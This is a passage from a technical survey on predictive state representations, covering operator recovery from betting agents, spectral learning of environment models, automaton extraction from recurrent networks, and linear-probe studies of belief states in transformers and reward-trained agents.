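so b = 1 and a = −0.16, as before. With the estimates from the recovered table, the equations become 0.3 = a + 0.5b and 0.5 = a + 0.7b, which give b = 1 and a = −0.2. The recovered operators are those of a coin with biases of about 0.72 and 0.28. Each estimate was within 0.05 of the truth, but the biases are off by 0.08, because solving the equations magnifies errors.

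With d core tests, let S be the d × d matrix of their predictions after d histories. For each action-observation pair, let Y be the matrix of predictions for the same tests with that pair added in front. The operator is then YS⁻¹. S must be invertible, so no history's predictions can be a weighted sum of the others'. For the coin, the histories "tails" and "heads, then swap" would not work together, since both give p = 0.32.

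S must also stay invertible despite the errors, and Nayebi's sufficient condition for this is strict. With "none" and "heads" as the two histories, a perfect agent needs 49 lotteries per test to meet it, and an imperfect agent can have a regret of at most 0.005%, however many lotteries there are. The condition is easier to meet when the histories differ more. For example, p is close to 0.8 after five heads and 0.2 after five tails, so with these histories a perfect agent needs only 15 lotteries per test, and the largest acceptable regret is about 0.06%. The condition can be stricter than necessary, since the ten lotteries above did not meet it and still gave a usable answer. But an agent with a regret of 1% is far from meeting it.

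### Aliasing

Nayebi's other theorem about partial observability concerns memory and requires only fair bets. An agent aliases two histories if its memory is the same after both. It must then bet the same way after both, even if the right bets are opposite.

The histories "tails, then swap" and "heads, then swap" end with the same uninformative observation, but the chance of heads is 0.68 after the first and 0.32 after the second. An agent that remembers only the latest observation bets on heads with the same probability q in both cases. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second, so its average error rate is one half for any q. Each wrong bet has a regret of 0.53, so the average regret on this test is 0.265.

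In general, call a test decisive for a pair of histories if its probability is at least 0.5 + γ after one and at most 0.5 − γ after the other. Suppose the tester draws pairs of histories and tests at random, and let A be the share of draws in which the agent aliases the pair and the test is decisive. Then

average regret ≥ A × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

With a margin γ of 0.25 and A = 30%, the regret is at least 0.3 × 0.333 = 0.1, so an agent with a regret below 0.1 cannot alias that much.

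This also gives a lower limit on the unrepresented part. If an agent aliases two histories, every feature in its table has the same value in both rows, and so does every column of the projection. For the two histories above, the best common value for "toss heads" is 0.5, which leaves a remainder of 0.18 in each row and a total squared remainder of 0.065. A decisive test with a margin of 0.25 leaves a total of at least 0.125 if both rows have full weight. A remainder does not imply aliasing, as the earlier example of counting heads minus tails showed.

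The theorem also fails to detect many cases of aliasing. After one head the chance of another is 0.68, and after two it is 0.76. Both are above one half, so an agent can merge these histories and still choose the better side of a fair bet on the next toss. A threshold bet can separate them, but the penalty for merging is small. When the alternative is a lottery with a 0.72 chance of winning, an agent that merges the two histories loses at least 2.8% of its chance of winning, averaged over both.

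Nayebi also shows that if two agents' regret approaches zero on the same set of bets, and neither agent draws distinctions beyond those the bets require, their memories are the same up to relabelling. The relabelling need not be linear, so the tables of their activations can still have different captured shares.

### What the method demands

The agent has to accept arbitrary bets and try to win them. A program trained to play one game can't take bets on anything else. A language model can, but its answers reveal its predictions only if it is trying to win. If it misunderstands the lottery or prefers certain kinds of answer, that will also affect the estimates. To measure the regret, the tester also has to know the true probabilities or play the bets out many times.

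The tests must also be informative. If almost every test has a probability near one half, an agent does about equally well whichever way it bets. If the same bet is almost always right, an agent that always makes it does well without any memory. Nayebi assumes that neither case holds. The second case also undermines the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that every good controller must be a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues point out that a policy that takes the same action in every state can satisfy the theorem.

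An agent can have low average regret and still predict poorly on a group of rarely drawn tests. Suppose the group makes up 10% of all draws and the agent's overall regret is 0.01. With a margin of 0.25, the aliasing bound still allows the agent to merge histories on a decisive test in 30% of the draws within that group. Assessing what the agent represents about a rarely tested part of the environment therefore requires measuring regret there separately.

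Finally, the tester has to offer the agent many bets after the same history. For the coin, recovering the operators takes 14 predictions after each of two histories, and each prediction takes 15 lotteries, for a total of 420 bets. If the agent is a program, the tester can save its memory after each history and start every bet from the saved copy. A robot has to go through the history again for each bet, and chance events may turn out differently. Nayebi therefore expects operator recovery to be practical only for restricted deployments with finite, resettable workflows, and suggests using the test-by-test estimates for frontier agents in open-ended settings.

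## Simulations and trained networks: estimating the matrices

The coin's tables had exact entries because we knew the coin's probabilities. For a real environment or agent, we have to estimate the entries by counting outcomes or querying a model. The spectral algorithm is the usual way to turn these estimates into a working model, and it has succeeded on small simulated environments and on neural networks that accept any input. The apparent rank is less reliable because it depends on the amount of data and the choice of histories and tests.

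### The spectral algorithm

Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon, in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations*, extended an algorithm for hidden Markov models to agents that choose actions. With histories as rows, it has five steps:

1. Choose a finite set of histories, including the empty one, and a finite set of tests.
2. Estimate the probability of each history followed by each test. This fills a block H of the Hankel matrix. For every pair of an action a and an observation o, fill another block, Hₐₒ, with that pair inserted between the history and the test.
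3. Take the singular value decomposition of H.
4. Keep the k largest modes and put their lists of weights on tests into a matrix V. The rows of HV are the histories' coordinates.
5. For each pair, find the k × k matrix that comes closest to turning every history's coordinates into those of the same history with the pair added.

The last step is a linear regression, and its solution is

Mₐₒ = (HV)⁺HₐₒV,

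where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. The start vector is the empty history's row of HV, and one more regression gives the end vector. Nothing here requires a guess about hidden states. If H has the same rank as the whole matrix and k equals that rank, the model becomes exact as the data grow.

For the coin that the observer only watches, H can be the three-by-three table from the first section. The block for heads is:

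| Past \ future | empty | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| H | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| T | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

If we split each singular value evenly between pasts and futures, the empty past has the coordinates (1, 0), heads has (0.5, 0.3) and two heads have (0.34, 0.3). The operator for heads must map each of these vectors to the next, so its rows are (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5). Applying it to (0.34, 0.3) gives a first coordinate of 0.26, which is the correct probability of three heads.

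With k = 1, the operators for heads and tails each reduce to 0.5, so the model is a fair coin. It assigns ten heads in a row a probability of 0.001, but the correct value is 0.054. The small error in the table compounds over a long sequence.

### Planning with an estimated model

Boots and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated robot in a square room with coloured walls and an obstacle in the middle. The robot could move forward, turn by 15 degrees, or do both, and its only input was a camera image of 16 by 16 pixels. The data were 10,000 runs of seven random actions each. Exact images almost never recur, so instead of counting sequences, they recorded in the table how similar each run's first three images were to 2,000 reference sequences, and did the same for its last three.

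The robot used the learned five-dimensional model to plan routes to a spot directly facing the blue wall. From 100 random starting points, it took 22.8 actions on average, compared with 291.5 when it chose actions at random. A planner that knew the robot's true position and faced no noise needed 12.8.

This is good evidence that a small linear model can support planning, but it is little evidence of the environment's rank, because Boots and colleagues chose five as the smallest number that produced good plans.

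Larger environments need larger tables, which soon no longer fit in memory. Hamilton, Fard and Pineau (2013), in *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States*, avoided building the full table by giving each history and each test a short random vector and adding up the data in this compressed form. They tested this on a 47-state maze in which the agent sees only nearby walls, using 10,000 training runs and models of at most five dimensions. The compressed models predicted about as well as the uncompressed one at short range and better at long range, and took a fraction of the time to build. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that compression removed some of the noise.

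Hamilton and colleagues also used PocMan, a version of the video game Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states in which the player sees only its surroundings. The uncompressed method ran out of memory. The compressed models could play, but a controller that reacted only to the latest observation scored higher. The models beat that controller only after Hamilton and colleagues made food scarce and stopped the player from sensing which direction the food was in. A high score in the original game is therefore weak evidence that a player represents anything hidden.

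### From operators to hidden states

The spectral algorithm recovers operators in arbitrary coordinates. Shaw and colleagues add a step that looks for the coordinates in which the operators describe hidden states. Summing an action's operators over all observations gives the effect of taking the action without seeing the result. For the coin, the operators for heads and tails sum to the identity matrix, because a toss doesn't change the bias. The operator for heads, with rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5), has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2, which are the two possible biases.

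If an action changes the state, Shaw and colleagues first multiply each of its operators by the inverse of their sum. The eigenvalues of each product are the probabilities of the corresponding observation in each hidden state, and the eigenvectors give the coordinates. The method requires the sum to be invertible. It also cannot separate states that give the same observation probabilities under every action of this kind, so for those states it recovers only the transitions between groups.

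Shaw and colleagues simulated small standard problems, including Tiger, in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, and a version of the earlier float-and-reset problem with three or four states. They gathered between 1,000 and a million random steps and repeated each experiment 100 times. The probabilities they recovered approached the true ones. Expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and refitting the model, learned to predict the observations but got the hidden dynamics wrong.

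The difference hardly affected planning as long as the observations included the reward. It did matter in a simulated hallway where the goal was to reach the middle, where the observations were ambiguous. Rewarding the recovered middle state produced the right behaviour, but only after the estimated transitions had begun to converge. The experiments ran for up to ten million steps. Shaw and colleagues say the size of the Hankel matrix restricts their method to environments with few states.

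### Data from an agent that reacts

Shaw and colleagues estimate an entry from one long recording by counting how often the whole sequence occurs and dividing by how often its actions occur. The earlier example of two tosses showed that this gives wrong answers for an agent that reacts to what it sees, so they explore with uniformly random actions.

Take a softer version of the earlier agent that tossed again only after heads. It always tosses first, then tosses again with probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, and otherwise swaps. On average, 1,000 runs give these counts:

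| Two tosses | Runs | Share of double tosses | Chance of tossing again | Runs ÷ chance | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 306 | 61.2% | 0.9 | 340 | 0.34 |
| heads, tails | 144 | 28.8% | 0.9 | 160 | 0.16 |
| tails, heads | 16 | 3.2% | 0.1 | 160 | 0.16 |
| tails, tails | 34 | 6.8% | 0.1 | 340 | 0.34 |

Plain counting gives two heads a probability of 0.612. Importance weighting gives the correct value, 0.34, by dividing each run's count by the probability of the agent's choices, given what it had seen when it made them. Boots and colleagues allow for this weighting in their algorithm and credit it to *Learning predictive state representations using non-blind policies* (Bowling, McCracken and colleagues, 2006). A non-blind policy is one that reacts to observations. In the experiment by Boots and colleagues, the weights were all equal and cancelled out.

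The correction makes the estimates noisier. Each of the 16 runs with tails and then heads counts ten times, so the standard error of that entry is about 0.04, compared with 0.012 if the agent had tossed twice in every run. Reaching the lower error with the reactive agent takes about 12 times as many runs, and this factor grows with each further step at which the agent rarely takes the required action. If the agent never tosses after tails, weighting can't fill in the missing entries.

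Hamilton and colleagues had a related problem when they let the agent explore in the direction of its goal. With about 10,000 runs, the results were no better than with random exploration and often worse, because a few very large entries dominated the table and made the singular value decomposition unstable.

Data from a competent agent's normal behavior is the hardest to estimate the matrices from, because the agent reacts to everything it observes and avoids most actions. To apply the 2026 proposal, it would be better to estimate the environment's matrix from separate random exploration and use the agent's data only to estimate the agent's own matrix.

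### Small modes that matter

Kulesza, Nadakuditi and Singh showed in 2014 that dropping a mode can produce a model with the largest possible error, however small the mode's singular value is.

In a simple example, a coin is either red or blue, with equal probability, and stays that colour. The red coin lands heads with probability 0.501 and the blue one with probability 0.499. The agent can toss the coin or look at its colour. The histories are "none", "look, red" and "look, blue", and the tests are the empty test, "toss heads" and "toss tails". The resulting block has singular values of 1.5 and 0.001.

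The small mode is the only one that distinguishes red from blue. When an agent has just looked and seen red, a model learned from this block without that mode gives a 50% chance of seeing red again, but the true chance is 100%. Moving both biases closer to one half can make the mode's singular value as small as we like without changing this error.

The problem is the choice of tests. Adding "look, red" and "look, blue" raises the smaller singular value from 0.001 to 0.5, so nobody would drop it.

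Kulesza, Jiang and Singh (2015), in *Low-Rank Spectral Learning with Weighted Loss Functions*, turned this remedy into a theorem for systems without actions. Each sequence x gets a weight w(x), which multiplies its entries in the table, and the loss of a model is

L = Σ w(x)² (true probability of x − model's probability of x)².

If the table contains all histories and tests, and the weights shrink fast enough with length, the k-dimensional model's loss is at most σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …, the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

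We can check this on the coin with biases 0.8 and 0.2. With weights that halve at every toss, the infinite table has singular values of 1.146 and 0.059. Keeping one mode gives the fair coin, whose loss of 0.0030 is below the bound of 0.059² = 0.0035.

The weights make the sums finite, and they also affect which approximation is best. Kulesza and colleagues describe a rank-11 source that emits ten a's and then b's forever. A one-dimensional model that always predicts a is right for the first ten steps and wrong at every step afterwards, while one that treats a and b as equally likely is mediocre throughout. Which model is better depends on which sequences matter, so no approximation is best for every purpose. The captured share depended on the weights in the same way.

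In practice the table is finite, and the theorem suggests making it as large as possible. Kulesza and colleagues tested this on random hidden Markov models with 100 states. For models of rank 10, 30 and 50, the loss fell steadily as they increased the number of histories and tests from 10 to 100, including when they estimated the entries from samples. But they also constructed a case where adding one history and one test makes a finite loss infinite.

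When only a few rows and columns can be used, the choice of which ones strongly affects the error. Kulesza, Jiang and Singh (2015), in *Spectral Learning of Predictive State Representations with Insufficient Statistics*, tried 10,000 random choices of four histories and four tests for a single 100-state model. The errors varied widely, and the common choice of the shortest sequences did worse than average. The same paper proves that with an infinite table, no operator has a singular value above 1. Searching for small sets that nearly met this condition reduced the error about tenfold.

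That search does not work everywhere. In *Selecting Bases in Spectral learning of Predictive State Representations via Model Entropy*, Liu and Zhu (2016) applied it to PocMan with 200,000 random steps of data and found no relation between the operators' singular values and the accuracy of the predictions. They had more success choosing tests whose current predictions leave little uncertainty about the tests' next predictions. PocMan has 4 actions and 1,024 observations, so there are nearly 17 million possible two-step sequences, and 200,000 steps leave most of the table empty.

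### Reading rank from noisy data

Sampling also creates spurious modes. If we estimate the three-by-three coin table from N runs of two tosses, the estimated size of the bias mode has a standard error of about 0.5/√N, or 0.05 for 100 runs. For biases of 0.8 and 0.2, the true size is 0.18, which is easy to detect. For biases of 0.55 and 0.45, it is only 0.005, which is two standard errors from zero only after 40,000 runs. With 100 runs of a fair coin, a spurious second mode of about 0.05 would be normal.

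An estimated table therefore almost always has full rank, so counting its modes requires a cutoff. A cutoff above the noise excludes false modes, but it can also exclude a real mode that many predictions depend on, such as the red-or-blue mode. More runs lower the noise, and better tests can make a real mode larger. A reported rank means little unless it comes with the number of samples, the histories and tests, and the weights.

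Checking predictions on new data is a safer way to choose the rank than looking for a gap in the singular values. Kulesza and colleagues did this with a gigabyte of Wikipedia text, treating each character as an observation. With histories and tests of at most one character, predictions improved as the rank increased and then got worse, which suggests that the later modes were mostly noise. Allowing two characters increased the number of histories from 86 to 7,482 and improved predictions at every rank they compared.

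The same cutoff affects the captured share. Noise in the policy's table can raise the share, as the two-bit example showed, and a cutoff that is too strict can lower it. A feature may fall in the unrepresented part even though the policy uses it, because the chosen tests barely reveal it.

### Trained networks as black boxes

If a network assigns a probability to any sequence, a tester can compute each matrix entry directly, without sampling noise. Two older studies did this with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, updating an internal state after each one.

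Ayache and colleagues trained small networks with two recurrent layers on 48 artificial datasets from a competition, generated by automata and hidden Markov models with 6 to 73 states and 4 to 23 symbols. One more dataset contained English verbs spelled out letter by letter, and another contained fuel consumption in trucks. The researchers queried each network on every combination of several hundred pasts and futures, up to 1,400 of each, and extracted weighted automata with up to 100 states. With 800 pasts, 800 futures and 20 symbols, the blocks have about 13 million entries in total, many of them repeated.

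The automata nearly matched the networks in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a set of sequences, on all but two of the artificial datasets. This overstates how close the match is, because the formula weights each sequence by its probability, so errors on rare sequences barely affect the result, and because Ayache and colleagues report results from the best settings for each dataset.

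A stricter score compares the automaton's five most likely next symbols with the network's, where 1 is a perfect match. About 70% of the automata scored above 0.8. On one dataset, the best score was only 0.44, even though one automaton's perplexity was within 7% of the network's. That automaton gave 37% of the test sequences a negative "probability", which the researchers replaced with a tiny positive number.

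*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) avoids negative probabilities by extracting an automaton that is always in exactly one state, where each state has its own probabilities for the next symbol. The algorithm fills a table with the network's conditional probabilities, because the probability of a whole sequence shrinks towards zero as it gets longer, which would make all long pasts look alike. It merges pasts whose entries differ by no more than a tolerance, usually 0.1. It then compares the automaton with the network on sampled sequences and adds to the table any sequence on which they disagree.

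Weiss and colleagues compared this method with spectral extraction and with n-grams, which predict the next symbol from at most the last five. The networks had two layers with 20 to 100 units each. The spectral method used up to 1,000 pasts and 1,000 futures, and the n-grams used up to five million sampled sequences. The table shows how often each model's most likely next symbol differed from the network's:

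| Network's training data | Weiss and colleagues | Spectral | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 4 symbols | 8.4% | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Artificial, 10 symbols | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| English verbs, 33 symbols | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| Nine-state cycle, 2 symbols | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |

The n-grams did best on English verbs and on most of the other real-world data, where the last few symbols usually determine the network's prediction. They did worst on the cycle, because predicting it requires remembering a position from arbitrarily far back.

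The cycle also shows that a fitted rank can be a poor measure of the number of states. The method of Weiss and colleagues found nine states, but the spectral automaton listed as best had rank 80, although an exact table for a nine-state source has rank at most nine. Some of the extra modes may reflect small mistakes that the network had learned, and a lower rank may have matched the network equally well. A fitted rank can also be too low. For an artificial source with 69 states, Ayache and colleagues obtained a nearly perfect perplexity with only 11.

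Neither study included actions, but a policy network allows the same kind of access, so the policy's table can be almost free of sampling error. The environment's table can be equally exact if the environment is a program whose probabilities the tester can compute. Otherwise, the tester has to estimate it from samples. In the simulations above, such estimates were accurate only for environments with few states or for the few dimensions that a particular task required.

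## Experiments on activations: do networks hold predictive states?

The automata in the previous section reproduce a network's outputs but do not show what the network stores. Researchers with access to the activations can look for the environment's predictive state directly, usually with a linear probe, which is a linear regression that predicts a quantity from the activations. This regression is the same operation as the proposal's projection, so existing probe experiments already measure a version of the represented part.

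### Probes as projections

Take the table of activations described earlier and give the environment's table the same histories as rows. Projecting a test's column onto the activations is then a least-squares regression. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, note that including a constant in the regression is the same as centring both tables. Let vₜ be the variance of test t's prediction over histories, and let Rₜ² be the fraction of that variance that the regression explains. Then

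centred captured share = Σ vₜRₜ² / Σ vₜ.

The captured share is therefore an average of the probes' R² values, weighted by each test's variance. In the two-bit example, the policy that acts on b has an R² of 1 for test 1 and 0 for test 2, so its captured share of 80% is test 1's share of the variance.

Most experiments probe for the belief state instead of for separate tests. If a probe recovers the belief exactly, the captured share is 100% for any choice of tests, because every prediction is a weighted sum of the belief's probabilities. For the biased coin, the probe's fit and the captured share agree even when the fit is imperfect, because every prediction has the form a + bp. With three or more hidden states they can differ, because the probe's fit gives weight to a hidden state whose probability varies a lot, even if that state hardly affects the chosen tests.

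A probe on a large network can also get a high R² by chance. With 4,096 activations and 8,000 histories, activations unrelated to a test would still explain about 51% of its variance on the histories used to fit the probe. Good experiments therefore evaluate the probe on new histories or compare the trained network with an untrained one.

### Belief states in small transformers

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained to predict the next symbol from a source called Mess3. This source has three hidden states, each with its own symbol. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05, then emits the symbol of the state it is now in with probability 0.85.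 An observer's belief about the hidden state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. The beliefs that an observer can reach from different symbol histories form a fractal.

The network had four layers, each of which read from and added to a residual stream of 64 numbers at each position. A regression from these 64 numbers to the three belief probabilities reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

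Three checks make it unlikely that the fit is a coincidence. The fit improved gradually during training, along with the network's predictions. A regression fitted to 20% of the histories worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the regression mapped every history to the centre of the triangle.

But Mess3 cannot be used to distinguish a belief about the hidden state from a prediction of the next symbol, because the three next-symbol probabilities determine the belief. The two can be distinguished with a second source, which repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so remembering it is only useful for predicting the third. The network still remembered such differences. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances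 between the beliefs read from its activations, while distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31%.

For this source, the regression recovered the whole belief only from the joined activations of all layers, so the choice of layers can change the captured share. Joining layers also gives the regression several times as many columns, which makes a good fit easier, and the controls above were for Mess3, not this source.

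Good prediction does not require a linear representation. The same paper mentions a hand-built transformer that predicts the second source perfectly without representing the belief linearly. Experiments have found that trained networks do represent it linearly, but a network that did not could have a low captured share and still predict perfectly.

### How attention builds a belief

An ideal observer updates its belief one symbol at a time. A transformer's attention layer instead adds up contributions from all past symbols at once, with weights that cannot be negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 to find out how they deal with this. They found that attention roughly computes

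π + Σₛ (Pr(state now | symbol s) − π),

where π is the belief before any symbols. Each symbol contributes its own correction, as if it were the only one observed. If x is the chance of moving to each of the other states, a correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x with every step.

In one of their settings, x is 0.15 and a state shows its own symbol 60% of the time. After a run of one symbol, the formula and the exact calculation give these probabilities for the matching state:

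| Length of run | Sum of corrections | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| very long | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The sum overshoots because later symbols partly repeat the information in earlier ones. In the trained networks, the attention weights decayed at the predicted rate, and the activations after attention formed a fractal that differed from the fractal of exact beliefs. The next layer, which works on each position separately, transformed the first fractal into the second. Like the count of heads minus tails in the earlier coin example, the sum has much of the right information in a form that is not quite linear.

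If x is above 1/3, the source tends to leave its current state and 1 − 3x is negative, so a symbol is evidence for a state at one step and against it at the next. A network with a single attention head could not represent this alternation, since the head's weights cannot change sign, and it predicted worse. With a second head that contributed in the opposite direction, the network learned the full pattern.

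This explanation is more informative than a probe result because it predicts both the network's weights and what a regression can read from the network. The match was closest when states showed their own symbol between 20% and 60% of the time, and gradually worsened outside that range.

### Linear dimension and hidden states

An earlier section described systems with a linear dimension of 3 that no finite number of hidden states can reproduce. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, asked which description networks learn in such cases. They used three sources, all with a linear dimension of 3:

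| Source | Smallest hidden Markov model | Smallest quantum model |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 states | not needed |
| Bloch Walk | infinite | one qubit |
| Moon | infinite | infinite |

In the Bloch Walk, the predictive state is a point (x, z) in a disc. With the experiment's parameters, the four symbols have probabilities of about 0.25 ± 0.069x and 0.25 ± 0.069z. The card game needed four hidden states because its predictions reached all four corners of a square. The Bloch Walk's predictions approach the edge of the disc, and no polygon covers a disc exactly.

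Transformers and recurrent networks trained to predict these sources all represented the three-dimensional description linearly. The similarities between pairs of predictive states matched those read from the activations with an R² of at least 0.99, while randomly initialised networks gave poor fits. The three coordinates are real numbers, which the networks can store without doing anything quantum.

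Riechers and colleagues also tried to read the beliefs of approximate models, which remember only the last three symbols, from the activations. The R² was between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon source. These results are weaker evidence than the nearly perfect fit to the three-dimensional description, which untrained networks do not show, because many beliefs in an approximate model are either identical or at right angles, and smoothly varying activations could hardly match them.

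Networks can also use far fewer dimensions than the linear dimension. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) ran three Mess3 sources and two Bloch Walks side by side and combined their five symbols into one of 432 tokens. The linear dimension of the combined source is 3⁵ = 243, so its predictive states vary in 242 dimensions. Tracking each source separately takes only two dimensions per source, or ten in total. In the trained network, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations. If the network had tracked the combined state, it would have needed 135 dimensions to hold the same share.

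This is a problem for the captured share, as two coins show. Suppose the chances of heads for coins A and B are 0.5 + a and 0.5 + b, where a and b are each 0.18 or −0.18, independently. A network that stores both numbers has everything it needs. But the chance that both coins land heads is

(0.5 + a)(0.5 + b) = 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b + ab,

and the last term is not a linear function of a and b. A linear projection captures 94% of the variation in this prediction. The chance that the coins land the same way is 0.5 + 2ab, and the projection captures none of that. The network can still get both right, because the last step of a transformer exponentiates sums and so turns them into products.

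The unrepresented part can therefore include predictions that the network makes correctly. When the sources are independent, a network can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking each one separately, which takes fewer dimensions than the smallest generating model has states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* had suggested that the network would need as many dimensions as that model has states.

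Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, so separate tracking was no longer exact. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then expanded them later if the noise was high enough. A low captured share early in training may therefore reflect the order in which networks learn rather than what they could eventually represent.

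### A hidden variable in ordinary text

These sources are much simpler than language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried to bring the experiment closer to language. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour. A smaller model with 110 million parameters then learned to predict this text without any information about the directions.

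Because Jerpelea controlled the process, he could calculate the belief of an ideal observer who knew everything about it. A probe on the smaller model's best layer had an R² of 0.49 on new documents. The probe's most likely direction was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

Most of this does not require knowledge of the ring. Another model, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, had an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Both models had learned to recognise the eight directions from their effects on the text, so only the difference of 0.08 is evidence that the first model learned how the hidden variable moves. The two models scored the same on the part of each document before the first change of direction, where knowledge of the ring does not help.

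The ring also appeared in the average activations for the eight directions. A circle in the correct order explained 38% of the variance between these averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Jerpelea did not edit the activations, so the evidence is correlational.

This variable would account for very little of a table of next-token predictions, because each token carries only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about it. The captured share would therefore mostly reflect the rest of the language, whereas a belief probe gives the variable full weight.

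### Readable but unused

A probe can also find information that the network does not use. Suppose one unit holds an approximate copy of p, varies strongly and drives the output, while another holds an exact copy that is a million times smaller and does not affect the output. A least-squares probe puts all its weight on the second unit because that gives a perfect fit.

Emneby and colleagues found something close to this in the original Mess3 network. They changed its activations so that the probe would read a different belief, then checked whether the next-symbol probabilities changed to match. They compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with a search for the directions that best control the output.

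| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error after editing | Variance along the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Search for control | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The least-squares probe read the belief most accurately, but editing along its directions barely changed the output. The cause is in the regression formula. For each principal component of the activations, the weight is

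covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of histories and λ is the size of the penalty. With λ = 0, a component with almost no variance can get an enormous weight. More data would not have helped, since Emneby and colleagues already used every sequence of up to eight symbols.

The ridge result supports the original claim because it shows that this network has a belief-like representation in directions that do control its output. The fit in those directions is coarser, with a typical error of 0.06 instead of 0.01. The edits were just before the output, so they do not show how the network updates its belief.

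The result is less encouraging for the 2026 proposal, because the projector Π is exactly the least-squares probe. It counts a faint direction in the activations as much as a strong one, just as it fully counted the small difference in the policy that went left with probability 0.51 or 0.49. Projecting onto only the largest modes of the activations should help, although a network could also use a small mode, which this would miss.

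Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply such a limit in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They gave 12 open language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, long sequences from four-state hidden Markov models. With enough context, the models' predictions usually approached the best possible ones. They then probed only the top principal components at each layer and edited them. They found low-dimensional representations that drove the predictions, but also information in earlier layers that later computation bypassed.

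They also trained a small one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model. It predicted mostly from a window of recent symbols, and a theoretical predictor based on the last eight symbols almost exactly reproduced its output weights. Such a network can predict well without carrying a belief forward from one step to the next.

### Agents trained on reward

The networks described so far were trained to predict. An agent trained only on reward has less reason to represent its environment. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether such agents represent it anyway. They trained recurrent networks with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, and measured the mutual information between the network's memory and the correct belief, i.e. how many bits of information one gives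 about the other.

One task was a T-shaped maze. The agent sees at the start whether the treasure is up or down, walks along a corridor 50 cells long, and has to turn the right way at the end. The mutual information and the agents' returns rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67, and no agent with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return. The correlations were between 0.53 and 0.60 in a longer maze, a noisy maze and two tasks about climbing a mountain in poor visibility.

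The total number of bits may not show whether the agent remembers where the treasure is. The maze has 51 positions and two possible places for the treasure, so position accounts for 5.67 of the 6.67 bits. An agent that knew its exact position but had forgotten where the treasure was would still be above the 5-bit threshold, yet it would turn the wrong way half the time. Tracking position helps a network trained with Q-learning, because a reward is worth less the further away it is.

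Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, which the agents observed with noise. During training, the agents' memory gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones, and this continued long after the agents had learned the best policy. Some irrelevant information remained, and with four irrelevant variables it still exceeded the relevant information. An agent's activations can therefore contain information about parts of the environment that its policy does not use.

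Mutual information counts every kind of dependence, including the nonlinear kinds that the captured share leaves out. For instance, the count of heads minus tails has full mutual information with p but does not capture all of p's variation. The mutual information, in bits, that Lambrechts and colleagues report therefore cannot be converted into a captured share.

Reading the belief from the memory also tests only one direction. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, trained one network to translate the agent's memory into the correct belief and another to translate the belief back into the memory. If an agent remembers the order of past rewards when only their number matters, the first translation can work but the second must fail. They also checked whether each translation led to the same rewards.

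One study compared agents trained only on reward with agents that also had to predict their next observations and rewards. Even when both kinds played optimally, the memories of the predicting agents were closer to the correct beliefs. In one harder task, ten levers gave a reward of 1 or 5, and an eleventh gave a smaller reward but revealed which of the others was best. Only the predicting agents learned to use the eleventh lever well. An agent can therefore play optimally without holding a compact predictive state. The captured share would not detect this difference between the agents, because extra distinctions in memory never lower it.

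### From belief to action

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines both what a language model represents and what it does. The model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, moved through a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step, so "belief" here means what a probe could read about the current state, not an inference about something hidden.

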